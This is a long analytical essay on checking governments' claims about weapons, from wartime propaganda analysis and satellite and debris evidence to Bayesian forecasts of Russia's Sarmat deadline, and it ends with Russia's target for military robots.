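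The analysts were right that the weapon existed. The first V-1 flying bombs fell on London in mid-June 1944, and V-2 rockets followed in September. But the Allies had intelligence reports about the German rocket projects, according to German History in Documents and Images, so propaganda was not their only evidence. The analysts' estimate of the timing was more original, but it could show only when German leaders expected to have the weapon, and those leaders could misjudge how soon their engineers would finish it. If Goebbels had begun a campaign in November 1943, the three-month rule would have predicted the weapon by February 1944, four months before the first V-1 landed.

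Most of George's book is about American analysts at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), who studied German broadcasts and newspapers throughout the war. In twenty case studies, George reconstructs the analysts' reasoning and compares their conclusions with German documents obtained after the war. He scored only the inferences he could check against the historical record, and most of those were accurate. This score does not measure the reliability of the three-month rule, because it covers the work of the FCC analysts, who did less well than the British on the V-weapons.

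Even a high hit rate can overstate how well the method works. The inferences that could be checked against documents may have been easier than the others, and a correct guess about something obvious counts as much as a correct guess about a secret. Still, few studies of official statements have had such a good check, because enemies rarely capture a government's private files. The captured papers included nearly 6,800 pages of Goebbels's diary from 1942 and 1943, which Doob used in *Goebbels' Principles of Propaganda* to study how Goebbels worked.

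The FCC analysts also missed things they were not looking for. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in 1942, nobody had told them to watch for German worries about the region, and they kept searching for signs of what Germany thought about an invasion across the English Channel or in northern Europe. George also recognised that, to preserve surprise, a government may skip the propaganda before a major operation, which is what Lindsey's theory would predict.

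American analysts had another success with propaganda analysis in Korea. In *Propanal*, a US Army thesis, Terrazas (2021) reports that by 1 November 1950 they had noticed a very unusual propaganda campaign in China. From this alone, they inferred that at least 100,000 Chinese troops had entered the war, while other intelligence agencies reported 18,000 "volunteers". The higher figure was much closer to the truth. Terrazas also repeats claims that propaganda analysis would have predicted the Berlin blockade, but these deserve little weight because analysts made them after the event.

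The British and Korean successes both depended on a change in what a government told its own people, rather than on a boast to foreigners. The method is less useful when leaders can break promises at home with little penalty, as Russian officials repeatedly did with Sarmat.

### What each condition predicts

The table compares these incentives with the national records.

| Condition | Predicted bias | Do the records bear it out? |
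|---|---|---|
| The state is weak and its rival cannot check | Overstate | Mostly. Khrushchev's ICBM claims fit, but in 1956 the Soviets made their bomber force look small |
| The state is catching up and does not want to alarm its rival | Understate | Mixed. China's retracted J-20 forecast fits, but Mihalka's similar theory about the Soviets does not explain their boasts of the 1960s |
| A surprise move is near | Deny or say nothing | Yes, for the missiles in Cuba |
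| The capability is unique and cheap to counter | Say nothing | Yes, for American submarine tracking, though this is one case |
| The weapon is hard to counter and others will follow | Reveal | Partly. The United States revealed the F-117, but only after flying it for seven years |
| The speaker needs votes or money | Overstate performance and promise early dates | Yes, for Putin's tanks, Patriot and many Pentagon schedules |
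| Leaders promise their own public a weapon soon | Roughly accurate | Not reliably. The V-1 and Oreshnik arrived, but Sarmat missed four dates |

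## Checking a claim against evidence the speaker does not control

To show that a particular statement is false, a forecaster needs evidence that the official did not supply or could not easily have staged. Knowing that the official had a reason to exaggerate is not enough. The table ranks the main kinds of evidence roughly by how hard they are for a government to fake, starting with the hardest.

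| Evidence | What it can confirm | What it can't confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Use in war and recovered debris | The weapon exists and troops can fire it | How often it works, or how many are left |
| Observed flight tests | The missile flies, and at least how far | How many exist, or whether ordinary crews can launch them |
| Satellite images of bases and factories | Construction, and the number of large objects outdoors | What is inside a silo or bunker, or whether it works |
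| Treaty data that inspectors can check | How many weapons of the listed types a state has deployed | Anything the treaty leaves out |
| Audits | Delays, costs and missing test results | Secret programmes |
| Budgets, contracts and tenders | What a government has ordered | Whether the factory delivered it |
| Parades and official video | Roughly what the weapon looks like | Whether the object on show is real |

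Wreckage is the best evidence of this kind because the enemy collects it, and the government that fired a missile can't choose which pieces survive or who photographs them. The enemy may also have reasons to misdescribe what it finds, so fragments that outside experts have examined are more reliable than a defence ministry's account of them.

Commercial satellite companies now sell pictures of most military bases, and building a convincing fake base would be expensive. The pictures are best for counting large objects in the open. After Ukrainian drones attacked five Russian air bases in June 2025, images showed seven destroyed Tu-95 bombers, according to Kristensen and colleagues. An image of a new silo shows that it was built, but not how reliable the missile is. At Uzhur, an image could not even show whether a Sarmat missile was inside.

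Russia and China publish little that resembles the audits of American weapons, so forecasters often have to work from contracts and leaks. These are most useful when they reveal problems. The Russian defence ministry was due to receive four modernised Tu-160M bombers in 2025 but had received only two by early January 2026. The trade ministry has sued the manufacturer over delays, which a government is unlikely to do just for appearances. Officials had scheduled flight tests of Russia's next bomber, the PAK DA, for February 2026, but internal factory papers obtained by a private intelligence firm indicated that workers were still assembling the first prototype, which was meant for ground tests.

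### The last missile at Kozelsk

Interfax's *Russian Strategic Missile Forces unit in Orenburg region rearmed with Avangard systems* reported a December 2024 promise by Sergei Karakayev, who commands Russia's rocket forces, that the missile division at Kozelsk would finish switching to Yars ICBMs in 2025. In his next annual interview, two weeks before the deadline, Karakayev announced that crews had loaded the last missile into its silo that week. The defence ministry's television channel showed the loading.

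But in March 2026 Kristensen and colleagues examined satellite images and found two silos where the upgrade had not begun, along with signs of minor work at some others. The division has three regiments of ten silos each, so at most 28 of the 30 (93%) could have been ready. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has only 24 silo-based Yars, which would lower the figure to 80%. Crews have been loading about two missiles a year, and at that pace finishing the upgrade would take one to three more years.

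The video was probably genuine, but it could show only that one missile went into one silo. Karakayev may have meant the last missile in the current plan, with two silos left for later, though he did not say so. In the same interview he said the first regiment at another base, Tatishchevo, had gone on combat duty with silo-based Yars. Images from February 2026 showed construction under way at five silos of the first regiment to be upgraded there, with completion still several years away.

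A February analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) presented the completion of Kozelsk as the main news of 2025 in replacing older missiles with Yars. A reader who found both the interview and the analysis might have counted two sources for a claim that came only from Karakayev.

### Warheads in Belarus

In late December 2023 Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, said Russia had finished shipping nuclear weapons to his country. A year later he said Belarus was hosting "dozens" of warheads. In June 2026 the Russian foreign ministry still described the weapons as stationed there, according to Sputnik's *Russian Nuclear Weapons in Belarus Deterring Ukraine, NATO* (2026).

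The most likely place to store the warheads is an old Soviet depot at Asipovichy. Since 2023, builders have added four layers of fencing, a guarded entrance and mounds for air defences. They have also started a railway line, but the line and its loading platform were still unfinished as of March 2026, although Kristensen and colleagues think warheads would most likely arrive by rail. They found no conclusive public evidence that any had arrived.

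Other clues suggest that the depot does have a nuclear purpose. Workers have put radiation indicators on nearby buildings, and tenders for the railway mention a site for handing out iodine, which protects people after a release of radiation. Officials had no obvious reason to invent such a detail for a railway tender.

Some confirmations were weaker than they sounded. Western officials told a magazine that the deployment had happened, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Depot In Belarus Shows New Upgrades Possibly For Russian Nuclear Warhead Storage* pointed out that they might have meant missile launchers, which Russia had certainly supplied. An earlier report had said the shipments were going to Prudok, a railway station over 200 km north of the depot, but the Federation's *Russian Nuclear Weapons Deployment Plans in Belarus* found no sign at the station of the construction needed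 to protect warheads.

In May 2026, Russian and Belarusian forces practised delivering mock warheads to Belarusian missile units (Foreign Policy Research Institute, *In The Latest Russia-Belarus Non-Strategic Nuclear Exercise, Putin and Lukashenka Show Teeth*, 2026). Belarusian Su-25 attack aircraft also took part, but the institute's *Lida Shuffle* (2026) concluded that the only nuclear aspect of their role was that they could carry either conventional or nuclear bombs. Such training shows that the two armies are preparing to handle nuclear warheads, but they could do all of it with the real warheads still in Russia.

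Lukashenko's claim is best left unscored. Warheads are small, so Russia could have brought some in by road or air and stored them in a bunker while builders worked around it. But if the shipments ended in 2023, Russia has kept nuclear weapons for more than two years either at an unfinished depot or somewhere that outside researchers have not found. The chance that his claim was true when he made it is probably below 50%.

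The Oreshnik missile's move to Belarus is much better supported. In December 2025 Ukraine's president said that the move was nearly complete but did not say where the missiles were going. In *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*, Lewis (2025) describes how he and two colleagues searched satellite images and picked out a former airfield five kilometres from the Russian border. A Reuters reporter then confirmed the location through his own contacts. The Russian defence ministry released its video four days after the researchers published, so the video could not have influenced their choice of site.

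### Debris marked 9M729

Russia at first rejected the whole American accusation of 2014 about the 9M729 cruise missile. By early 2019 it admitted that the missile existed but said its range did not exceed the 500 km that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty allowed. The remaining dispute was about the missile's range, which nobody outside the two governments could check.

In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had fired the missile at Ukraine 23 times since August. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) reviewed pictures of debris from the village of Lapaiivka, near Lviv. Images were first published in February 2026. Balmforth (2026), in *Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse*, reports that several fragments were marked "9M729" and that Lewis and analysts at Janes, a defence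 intelligence company, thought they were probably genuine. UNN's *Russia struck Kyiv on May 24 with a rare 9M729 missile* reports that a fragment with the same marking was found in the grounds of a Kyiv school in May.

Kristensen and colleagues write that the images "confirmed" the missile's use. Balmforth writes more cautiously that they "strongly indicate" it, because Ukrainian law enforcement sources supplied the images and Reuters could not verify their location or date. But a Reuters reporter saw a stamped fragment in person, and the debris resembles related Russian cruise missiles. Someone could have faked all of this, but it would have been hard to do well enough to fool the specialists.

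Ukrainian prosecutors say the missile that hit Lapaiivka on 5 October had travelled more than 1,200 km, at least 2.4 times the treaty limit, which would make the Russian denial false. The figure depends on a launch point that only Ukraine has reported, and Ukraine is not neutral. But it agrees with what American intelligence had concluded years earlier by other means, so the denial is very probably false. Outsiders had to wait about twelve years for evidence they could examine, and the treaty had ended by then.

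### What the commander left out

Karakayev's interviews are also useful for what they omit. An omission is informative when the speaker normally covers the subject and would want to announce any progress. Both conditions hold for the Sarmat upgrade, which Karakayev did not mention in 2024 or 2025. He still talked about new equipment, and in 2025, according to TASS, he reported that the rocket forces' drone fleet had more than doubled in a year.

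Karakayev also did not mention a new mobile ICBM in his 2024 and 2025 interviews. He had said in 2021 that engineers were developing it, in 2022 that it would be more mobile than Yars, and in 2023 that it would be stealthier and might eventually replace Yars. This omission is weaker evidence than his silence on Sarmat, because a government may have good reasons to stop discussing a missile in early development.

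An official figure that stays the same can also be informative. Karakayev said that modern weapons made up 88% of the rocket forces' arsenal at the end of 2023, and he gave the same figure a year later. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) concluded that modernisation, originally due to finish by the end of 2024, had stalled.

Outside estimates suggest where the official figure stalled. Kristensen and colleagues count roughly 324 Russian ICBMs. About 40 are Soviet-built Voevodas, and the other 284 make up 88% of the total, which matches the official figure. The match may be a coincidence, and it requires counting Avangard's old Soviet boosters as modern, as the ministry presumably does. If it isn't, the official figure can't rise much until Sarmat arrives or the army scraps some Voevodas. Karakayev's next interview is due in mid-December 2026, and an unchanged percentage would cast doubt on his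 promise to have the first Sarmat regiment on duty by the end of that month.

### The fake missiles of 2012

Sceptics also make mistakes, often by treating a false display as proof that no real capability exists. In April 2012 North Korea paraded six large missiles that appeared to be mobile ICBMs. The engineers Markus Schiller and Robert Schmucker studied close-up photographs and found that the fuel ports were in different places on different missiles, that the warheads were badly made, and that nobody had secured the missiles to their launchers. They called the parade a "dog and pony show". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2012) reported their view that North Korea was a long way from a credible ICBM and might not be making serious progress.

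Most analysts agreed that the missiles in the parade were mock-ups. In Arms Control Wonk's *Real Fake Missiles?* (2012), Jeffrey Lewis argued that they could still be part of a real missile program, because engineers normally build mock-ups before they build a missile. American intelligence spotted two mock-ups in North Korea in 1994, and the country tested missiles much like them in 1998 and 2006. Lewis also cited reports of about five ground tests of a large rocket engine in the months before the parade, which, if accurate, meant that North Korea had such an engine.

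North Korea paraded the missiles again in July 2013, and this time they matched one another. 38 North's *Real Fake Missiles* (2013), by Lewis and the aerospace engineer John Schilling, found that their rivet pattern was similar to that on wreckage from a North Korean space rocket. Schilling had worked out six ways to build such a missile from parts the country already had, giving ranges from 5,500 km to over 11,000 km. Lewis and Schilling thought a first flight could come at any time. The Asan Institute's *Assessment of North Korea’s Latest ICBM Mock-Up* was more cautious and found no proof either way.

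North Korea flew its first ICBM, the Hwasong-14, in July 2017, five years and three months after the parade. The missile on parade was a different one and is not known to have flown. Schiller and Schmucker were right that it was a mock-up, but wrong to doubt that the country was making serious progress. Lewis and Schilling judged the programme's direction correctly, but they expected the wrong missile and expected it too soon. A mock-up is decent evidence of research but almost no evidence of a fielded weapon.

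A lack of evidence is especially misleading when a government is working hard to hide something. *Deception in Covert Nuclear Weapons Development*, a 2016 RAND dissertation, notes that South Africa announced in 1993 that it had built a handful of nuclear bombs and dismantled them without the outside world noticing. In 1998, American officials first learned of India's nuclear test from CNN. In both cases, American officials had known that the country wanted the bomb and could probably make one, which was a better guide than the absence of visible activity.

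### What disappeared with New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The two governments exchanged figures, and inspectors could visit bases to check them. Russia's last figures, from 1 September 2022, were 1,549 warheads on 540 launchers. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

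Satellite images show how many submarines and silos a country has, but not how many warheads are on each missile. Kristensen and colleagues used to start from the official total and estimate how Russia had divided its warheads among its missiles. They assume, for example, that the submarine-launched Bulava carries four warheads, although it can carry six, because otherwise the force would probably exceed the limit. Such assumptions become less reliable with each year that passes without new data.

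Their estimates have become much less precise. The current one puts 892 warheads on land-based missiles and 704 on submarines. That total of 1,596 is 46 more than the treaty allowed, even without counting bombers. Yet they also write that Russia appears to have stayed below the limit. Both statements are reasonable only because the estimate could easily be wrong by more than 46. The American government was also uncertain. It was confident that Russia did not exceed the limits by a large amount in 2024, but thought it might have exceeded them by a small number for part of the year.

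Russia could in theory increase its deployed warheads by up to 60%. Arming the bombers would take hours or days, loading the submarines could take months, and changing the land-based missiles could take years. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for a year after the treaty expired, but Washington rejected a mutual commitment. DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* that talks on a replacement had not begun by late September 2026. Blinova (2026) reports in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* that Putin, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, but that agreement is too general to give analysts any numbers to check. Putin's offer expires in February 2027. Unless the data exchange resumes, outsiders will be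 able to detect whether Russia exceeded the limits by several hundred warheads, but not by fifty.

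## Turning a statement into a probability

Outside evidence seldom settles whether an official claim is true. More often a forecaster has a statement, a few earlier promises by the same people and some ambiguous satellite pictures, and has to decide how much each should count. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives a consistent way to combine them. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 75% is the same as odds of 3 to 1, or simply 3. The rule is:

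odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the capability is real, divided by the probability of seeing it if the capability is not real. A ratio above 1 raises the odds and a ratio below 1 lowers them. To turn odds back into a probability, divide the odds by the odds plus 1, so odds of 3 become 3/4.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has a working new missile, which gives odds of 30/70, or about 0.43. Suppose also that the state would announce success 90% of the time if the missile worked and 60% of the time if it did not. An announcement then multiplies the odds by 90/60, or 1.5, which raises them to 0.64 and the probability to about 39%. If the state says nothing, the forecaster multiplies the odds by 10/40, or 0.25, which lowers them to 0.11 and the probability to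 about 10%.

In this example, silence changes the forecast much more than the announcement does, because a state this eager to boast would rarely keep quiet about a real success. For the same reason, outsiders learned more from Karakayev not mentioning Sarmat in his annual interviews than from Borisov's 2023 announcement that it was on combat alert. Silence is much weaker evidence when a government seldom announces anything. If China would announce a new missile 10% of the time when it was real and 5% when it was not, silence has a likelihood ratio of 90/95 and lowers a 30% forecast only to 29%.

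### Different ratios for different claims

The invented official says that the army has tested a cruise missile that no defence can stop, and will have sixty by the end of 2030. Each part of this statement needs its own ratio because some parts would be much easier for the official to say falsely than others. The percentages below are also invented. Those in the third row are conditional on the missile existing, and those in the fourth are conditional on the army eventually getting sixty.

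| Claim | Before the statement | Said if true | Said if false | Ratio | After the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The missile has flown | 50% | 90% | 15% | 6 | 86% |
| No defence can stop it | 5% | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 6% |
| The army will get sixty | 40% | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 52% |
| It will have them by the end of 2030 | 30% | 80% | 70% | 1.1 | 33% |

The existence claim gets the highest ratio because foreign radars can often detect whether a missile has flown, and because Soviet and Russian leaders usually boasted about programmes that were at least under way. Performance claims may go unchecked until a war, so officials have little reason not to exaggerate. Promises about quantities and dates help win funding whether or not the factory can keep them.

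The chance of sixty missiles by the end of 2030 is 86% × 52% × 33%, or about 15%. A forecaster who applied a single ratio to the whole sentence would probably be far too trusting about the date or far too sceptical about the test.

These ratios don't apply to denials. A government will deny planning a surprise whether or not it is planning one, so the Soviet statement about Cuba in September 1962 deserved a ratio close to 1.

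### Starting from a short record

Bayes' rule needs a starting probability, and the obvious place to find one is the share of similar claims that came true. With few cases this share can be absurd. If an official has made two promises and kept both, a simple percentage makes the third certain. A better estimate is

(successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. It assumes, before looking at any cases, that every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. In effect, it adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Two promises kept out of two gives 3/4, none out of five gives 1/7, and none out of fifty gives 1/52. With no record, the rule gives 50%, which is too high for the chance that a new weapon meets its deadline.

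A success rate calculated from past promises already takes into account that officials made a promise. If they have set five dates and missed them all, 1/7 is the estimated probability that they will meet the next date they set. Multiplying that by another ratio because they have announced a sixth date would count the same statement twice.

### Sarmat by the end of 2026

Karakayev and Putin have promised that Sarmat will be on combat duty by the end of this year. To apply the rule, the forecaster first has to count the five missed dates: 2016, 2018–2020, 2021, 2022 and 2023. The first comes from RussianSpaceWeb and the second from Militarnyi's *Russia Prepares for Another Test of the Sarmat Intercontinental Missile* (2026). The third was a deputy defence minister's promise, reported at the time in *Russia to Deploy Sarmat ICBM in 2021* (Dahlgren, 2020). The last two come from a list of 13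 official statements compiled by Russia Matters (2026), a Harvard project. The 2023 date is from Putin's promise that February that the first launchers would go on duty "this year".

Meeting none of five dates gives a starting probability of 1/7, or about 14%, which is equivalent to odds of 1/6. The successful flight of May 2026 raises the estimate. If such a flight had a 90% chance of happening if the promise was going to be kept and a 15% chance if it was not, it multiplies the odds by 6. The activity at the Uzhur silo in June, where the crew may have loaded a missile, raises the estimate further. If the chances of seeing that activity were 60% and 20% in the same two cases, it multiplies the odds by 3. The odds become 1/6 × 6 × 3 = 3, which is a probability of 75%.

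Both ratios are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Multiplying them is correct only if the two signs are independent given the outcome, and they aren't, because a successful flight would encourage the rocket forces to start loading silos even if they were going to miss the deadline. The loading signs are therefore weaker evidence once the flight is known. Cutting their ratio from 3 to 1.5 gives odds of 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 60%. If they add nothing, the probability is 50%.

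The programme's history is another reason to go below 75%. The Insider's *Russia declared its Sarmat ICBM to be ready* describes internal documents obtained by Dallas Analytics, a Ukrainian firm. According to the documents, Sarmat's designers ordered a factory in October 2022 to ship missile components immediately to the division at Uzhur to meet Putin's deadline. The factory and the ministry had not agreed on the specifications, so the parts were shipped without an official accounting document, and the system was listed as "unaccounted for" for almost a year. A second missile, assembled that December, could not be sent to the division because it lacked the same document.

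A successful flight and a delivery of components to Uzhur had both already happened in 2022, but the deadline passed with no missile on duty. A forecaster who knew about both and had counted three missed dates by then would have started from 1/5 and reached 82% with the same ratios. One failure doesn't refute that forecast, since an 82% forecast should fail about one time in five. The delivery was also weaker evidence than a loader beside an open silo, and the silos are much closer to completion now. Still, the only earlier trial of these ratios went badly, so about 60% seems a fairer estimate than 75%.

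That figure is for the loose reading of "combat duty", which requires only one or two loaded missiles. The strict reading requires missiles in all six of the regiment's silos. If there is a one in ten chance of that when the ministry makes its declaration, the strict reading has a probability of about 6%. Two forecasters who agree about every photograph could still differ by more than fifty percentage points if they define "combat duty" differently.

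More evidence may arrive before the deadline. On 7 December Militarnyi reported notices closing airspace on 8–10 December near the Dombarovsky test silo, over Surgut and at the Kura range. The notices suggest another flight. It is better to choose the ratios before hearing the result. If the flight has an 80% chance of success when the promise will be kept and 50% when it won't, success has a ratio of 1.6 and raises the forecast from 60% to about 71%. Failure has a ratio of 0.4 and lowers the forecast from 60% to about 38%. A cancellation should change the forecast less, since crews also cancelled several attempts before the success in May.

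### Which past cases to count

The starting rate depends on the reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar. The table lists some defensible reference classes for Sarmat. Its last two columns use the original combined ratio of 18 and the lower ratio of 9, which allows for overlap between the two signs.

| Cases counted | Dates or targets met | Starting rate | With a ratio of 18 | With a ratio of 9 |
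|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarmat's separate dates | 0 of 5 | 14% | 75% | 60% |
| The same, without 2016 | 0 of 4 | 17% | 78% | 64% |
| The five, plus "experimental" duty in 2025 | 0 of 6 | 13% | 72% | 56% |
| Every dated Sarmat statement from 2020 to 2023 | 0 of 8 | 10% | 67% | 50% |
| Five weapons in Russia's 2011–2020 programme | 1 of 5 | 29% | 88% | 78% |

The fourth row is the least convincing because six of its eight statements promised the same year, 2022, so it counts one failure six times. Only six of the 13 statements that Russia Matters lists name a year. Most of the others say "soon" or "in the near future", which Putin and the ministry used more often after the 2022 date had passed.

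A narrow reference class, such as one missile's own deadlines, contains very similar cases but few of them, while a broad class has more cases, some with little in common with the present one. The 2011–2020 programme, for example, includes the Iskander, a short-range missile that Russian factories already knew how to build, so its success is weak evidence about a new heavy ICBM. Forecasters can reasonably try two or three classes and see whether the answer changes. In this case, the choice of class affects the answer less than the definition of combat duty does.

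A more serious problem for all these classes is that people remember failures better than successes. The T-14 and Star Wars became famous because they disappointed, and almost nobody writes about a howitzer that arrived on schedule. Tracy, in *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use*, cites research finding that people rely too much on their most extreme experiences when they forecast. A list of promises drawn from memory or news archives will therefore make officials look less reliable than they are. The remedy is to choose the promises before looking at outcomes, for example by taking every dated promise in ten years of a commander's annual interviews.

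Memory can also make weapons look more impressive than they are, since people remember the few that changed warfare. Tracy studied four Russian weapons first used in the war in Ukraine: Kinzhal, the Tsirkon cruise missile, Oreshnik and the UMPK glide bomb. All four performed differently than expected, some worse and others better, and foreign observers then came to see them as fairly ordinary weapons. Similarly, before poison gas was used in the First World War, people imagined a weapon with no defence, but by the end soldiers regarded it as one more unpleasant part of the fighting. Four weapons from one war are a small sample, but Tracy's argument supports a low starting probability both for claims that a weapon is unstoppable and for claims that it is useless.

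### How late is late?

The probability that a weapon will meet its deadline leaves out much of the information in the record. Someone planning a missile defence also wants to know whether a weapon that misses its date will arrive six months or ten years late. Estimating that requires a distribution of delays, which shows how often weapons arrive early, on time, a little late or very late.

Nine cases from the national records show how to build one.

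| Promise | Slippage |
|---|---|
| First Polaris patrol | At least 2 years early |
| Oreshnik in Belarus | None, if the official video is genuine |
| First ship launch of Conventional Prompt Strike | About 2 years, if the Navy keeps its 2027 date |
| Thirteen Arleigh Burke destroyers | About 2 years 8 months on average |
| Sarmat's first flight | About 3 years 4 months |
| Delivery of the submarine *Khabarovsk* | At least 4 years |
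| S-500 in service | At least 4½ years |
| Sarmat on combat duty, from the 2021 date | At least 4 years 11 months |
| T-14 in service | At least 8½ years |

The median delay is 3 years 4 months. Nobody can calculate a final average, because the last four delays are only minimums, but the median won't change, because those four will stay in the lower half of the table however long they turn out to be. The spread is also lopsided, because a weapon can be only a few years early but can be any number of years late, and some never arrive.

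A distribution also shows how to revise a forecast after a deadline passes. Five of the nine promises were more than three years late, and only one of those five is known to have been fulfilled before the end of the fourth year. A forecast for a weapon that is already very late should therefore account for that delay rather than treat the programme as new. The nine are mostly well-known cases, so the true median delay for all weapons is probably shorter.

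Missed intermediate steps give earlier warning of a delay. Dahlgren reported in February 2020 that Russia planned at least five Sarmat flight tests by the end of that year. The fifth known attempt took place in May 2026, almost five and a half years late. No flights had taken place by the end of 2020, so a forecaster could have concluded a year in advance that Russia would miss the 2021 deployment date.

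### What studies of technology forecasts have found

Few researchers have systematically checked old forecasts of military technology. Kott and Perconti (2018) did so for land warfare in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They collected 81 forecasts about 2020 from five sets of 1990s writings, which included a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an American intelligence officer. One forecast was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets. Ten senior US Army scientists then judged whether the forecasts had come true. At least four of them judged each forecast, and they could give partial credit.

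The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about information, such as sensors, command systems and cyberwarfare, averaged 0.87, and those about physical things, such as guns, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0044, or 0.035 if half-correct forecasts count as failures). Forecasts about weapons that hit targets in direct view scored lowest, at 0.50. In that category, some writers expected lasers on aircraft that could destroy other aircraft, while another predicted that there would be no laser weapons on ground or air platforms.

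These scores are much higher than the record of official deadlines, mainly because the test was easier. A forecast counted as true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had demonstrated a complete, tested system, offered one for sale, or used one even experimentally. The T-14 would probably pass that test. Kott and Perconti chose this standard because, they argued, armies often wait for a war before they buy, so fielding depends on politics as well as technology. The standard makes sense for a research manager, but someone facing the weapon needs to know when troops will have it.

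The study has other weaknesses. It removed the writers' caveats, turning "possible if research succeeds" into "will be available", which penalizes cautious writers. It also left out forecasts too vague to judge, which probably raised the score. The judges worked for the army whose technology they were often assessing, and they made their assessments about two years before 2020. The study did not count important technologies that none of the writers foresaw.

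Earlier studies, as Kott and Perconti summarise them, differ widely because they asked different questions.

| Study | Forecasts | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti, 2018 | 81 on land warfare | Demonstrated somewhere by 2020 | 76% |
| Albright, 2002 | Made in 1967 for the year 2000 | Judged correct by 2000 | About 80% for computers and communications, under 50% for other fields |
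| Parente and Anderson-Parente, 2011 | 18 on mental health care | Happened or not within 30 years | 72% |
| Fye and colleagues, 2013 | Technology events with a named year | Happened close to that year | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |

Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct if the event came within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the named year. For example, a forecast made in 2000 for 2020 would pass if the event happened between 2014 and 2026. Even with that allowance, only about one long-range forecast in seven succeeded. The four studies cover different fields and are not a controlled comparison, but their results fit the national records well. People are much better at predicting what engineers will eventually build than when they will finish it.

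None of the four studies tested official promises. The forecasters were mostly outside experts with no budget to defend, so their hit rates are at best a rough guide to how reliable a minister's date is.

### Keeping score

Forecasters should measure their own record as strictly as they measure an official's. The usual tool is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Squaring penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A forecast of 75% for Sarmat would score 0.06 if the missile goes on duty by the end of the year and 0.56 if it does not.

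Sarmat's five missed dates allow a small test of two ways to forecast, using Brier scores, where lower is better. Someone who trusted the official statements and gave each date a 90% chance would have scored 0.81 every time. Someone who used Laplace's rule, updating after each failure, would have given chances of 50%, 33%, 25%, 20% and 17%, for an average score of about 0.10. The rule would give the 2026 promise a 1 in 7 chance. If that promise were kept, the rule's average over all six dates would rise to 0.20, still far better than the 0.68 from trusting the statements.

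But someone who forecast 0% every time would average 0.17 over the same six and beat the rule, because the test uses a programme already notorious for delay. On a fair sample of promises, including some that were kept, always forecasting 0% would add a full point to the total each time it was wrong. A useful score needs many forecasts, each written down in advance with the exact interpretation of the claim that will be used to judge it.

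### Are the numbers false precision?

Many people will object that nobody knows enough to justify a figure such as 75%. The ratios of 6 and 3 were guesses, so their product is also a guess. With ratios of 2 and 1.5, which are not absurd, the same method gives 33%. The forecast for the end of 2026 also concerns a single event, so it can't be checked against a frequency, and a busy minister may remember the number and forget how uncertain it was.

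The method isn't precise enough to distinguish 72% from 75%, so a forecaster who reports the difference misleads the reader. It is more honest to summarize the loose Sarmat forecast as about 60%, with a range of 33% to 88% under other defensible assumptions.

A judgment stated without numbers still involves a guess. According to Liang, the US State Department recently judged that Russia's deployed warheads had "likely exceeded" the New START limits at the end of 2025. One reader may take "likely" to mean 55% and another 90%, and nobody can score the department on either figure. With explicit numbers, someone who disagrees with the 75% for Sarmat can change the ratio from 6 to 2 and recalculate the probability. One deadline can't be repeated, but a forecaster makes many forecasts, and about three-quarters of those given at 75% should come true.

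The objection is most persuasive when there is no evidence on which to base a likelihood ratio. Nobody outside Russia has measured how well Avangard evades defences, and Putin would call it invulnerable whether it was or not. In such cases, the forecaster should give the statement a ratio of about 1, keep the starting probability and say how little evidence supports that probability.

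## Government targets for military AI that have come due

The base rates so far come from missiles, aircraft and tanks. Governments have also set target dates for military AI and for autonomous weapons, which can move or attack with little human control, and enough of those dates have passed to score the targets by the same rules. Officials rarely define "robot" or "AI system", so the gap between the loosest and strictest readings of a target is often wider than it was for missiles.

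### Thirty per cent robots

In 2014 the Russian defence ministry approved a programme to develop military robots through 2025, according to RallyPoint's *Red Robots Rising*, and the minister, Shoigu, headed a commission on the subject. The best-known target from that period appears in a 2016 blog post, The Dragon's Tales' *Russia Aims to Have 30% of its Combat Power to be Robotic*, which says the country's Military-Industrial Commission had approved a goal of making about 30% of Russian combat power remotely controlled or robotic by 2025. Other accounts give the target as 30% of military equipment, which is easier to count than combat power.

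Halfway to the deadline, Russia was behind on drones, the most basic category. Chatham House writes that the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan exposed gaps in Russia's drone fleet, which had no loitering munitions (drones that circle and then dive on a target) in active service. In April 2025, with Russia at war in Ukraine, Putin said that Russian troops had received more than 1.5 million drones in 2024, along with over 4,000 armoured weapons and 180 aircraft and helicopters, according to Sputnik (2025). He said they still had too few FPV drones (small drones that a soldier flies through a video link).

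If every drone counts as one item of equipment, drones were 99.7% of the items in that list and the target was very easy to meet. Whoever set it in 2014 cannot have meant a plastic quadcopter to count the same as a tank. If the target was for 30% of combat vehicles, aircraft and ships to be robotic, Russia almost certainly missed it by a wide margin, though the ministry has not published a count.

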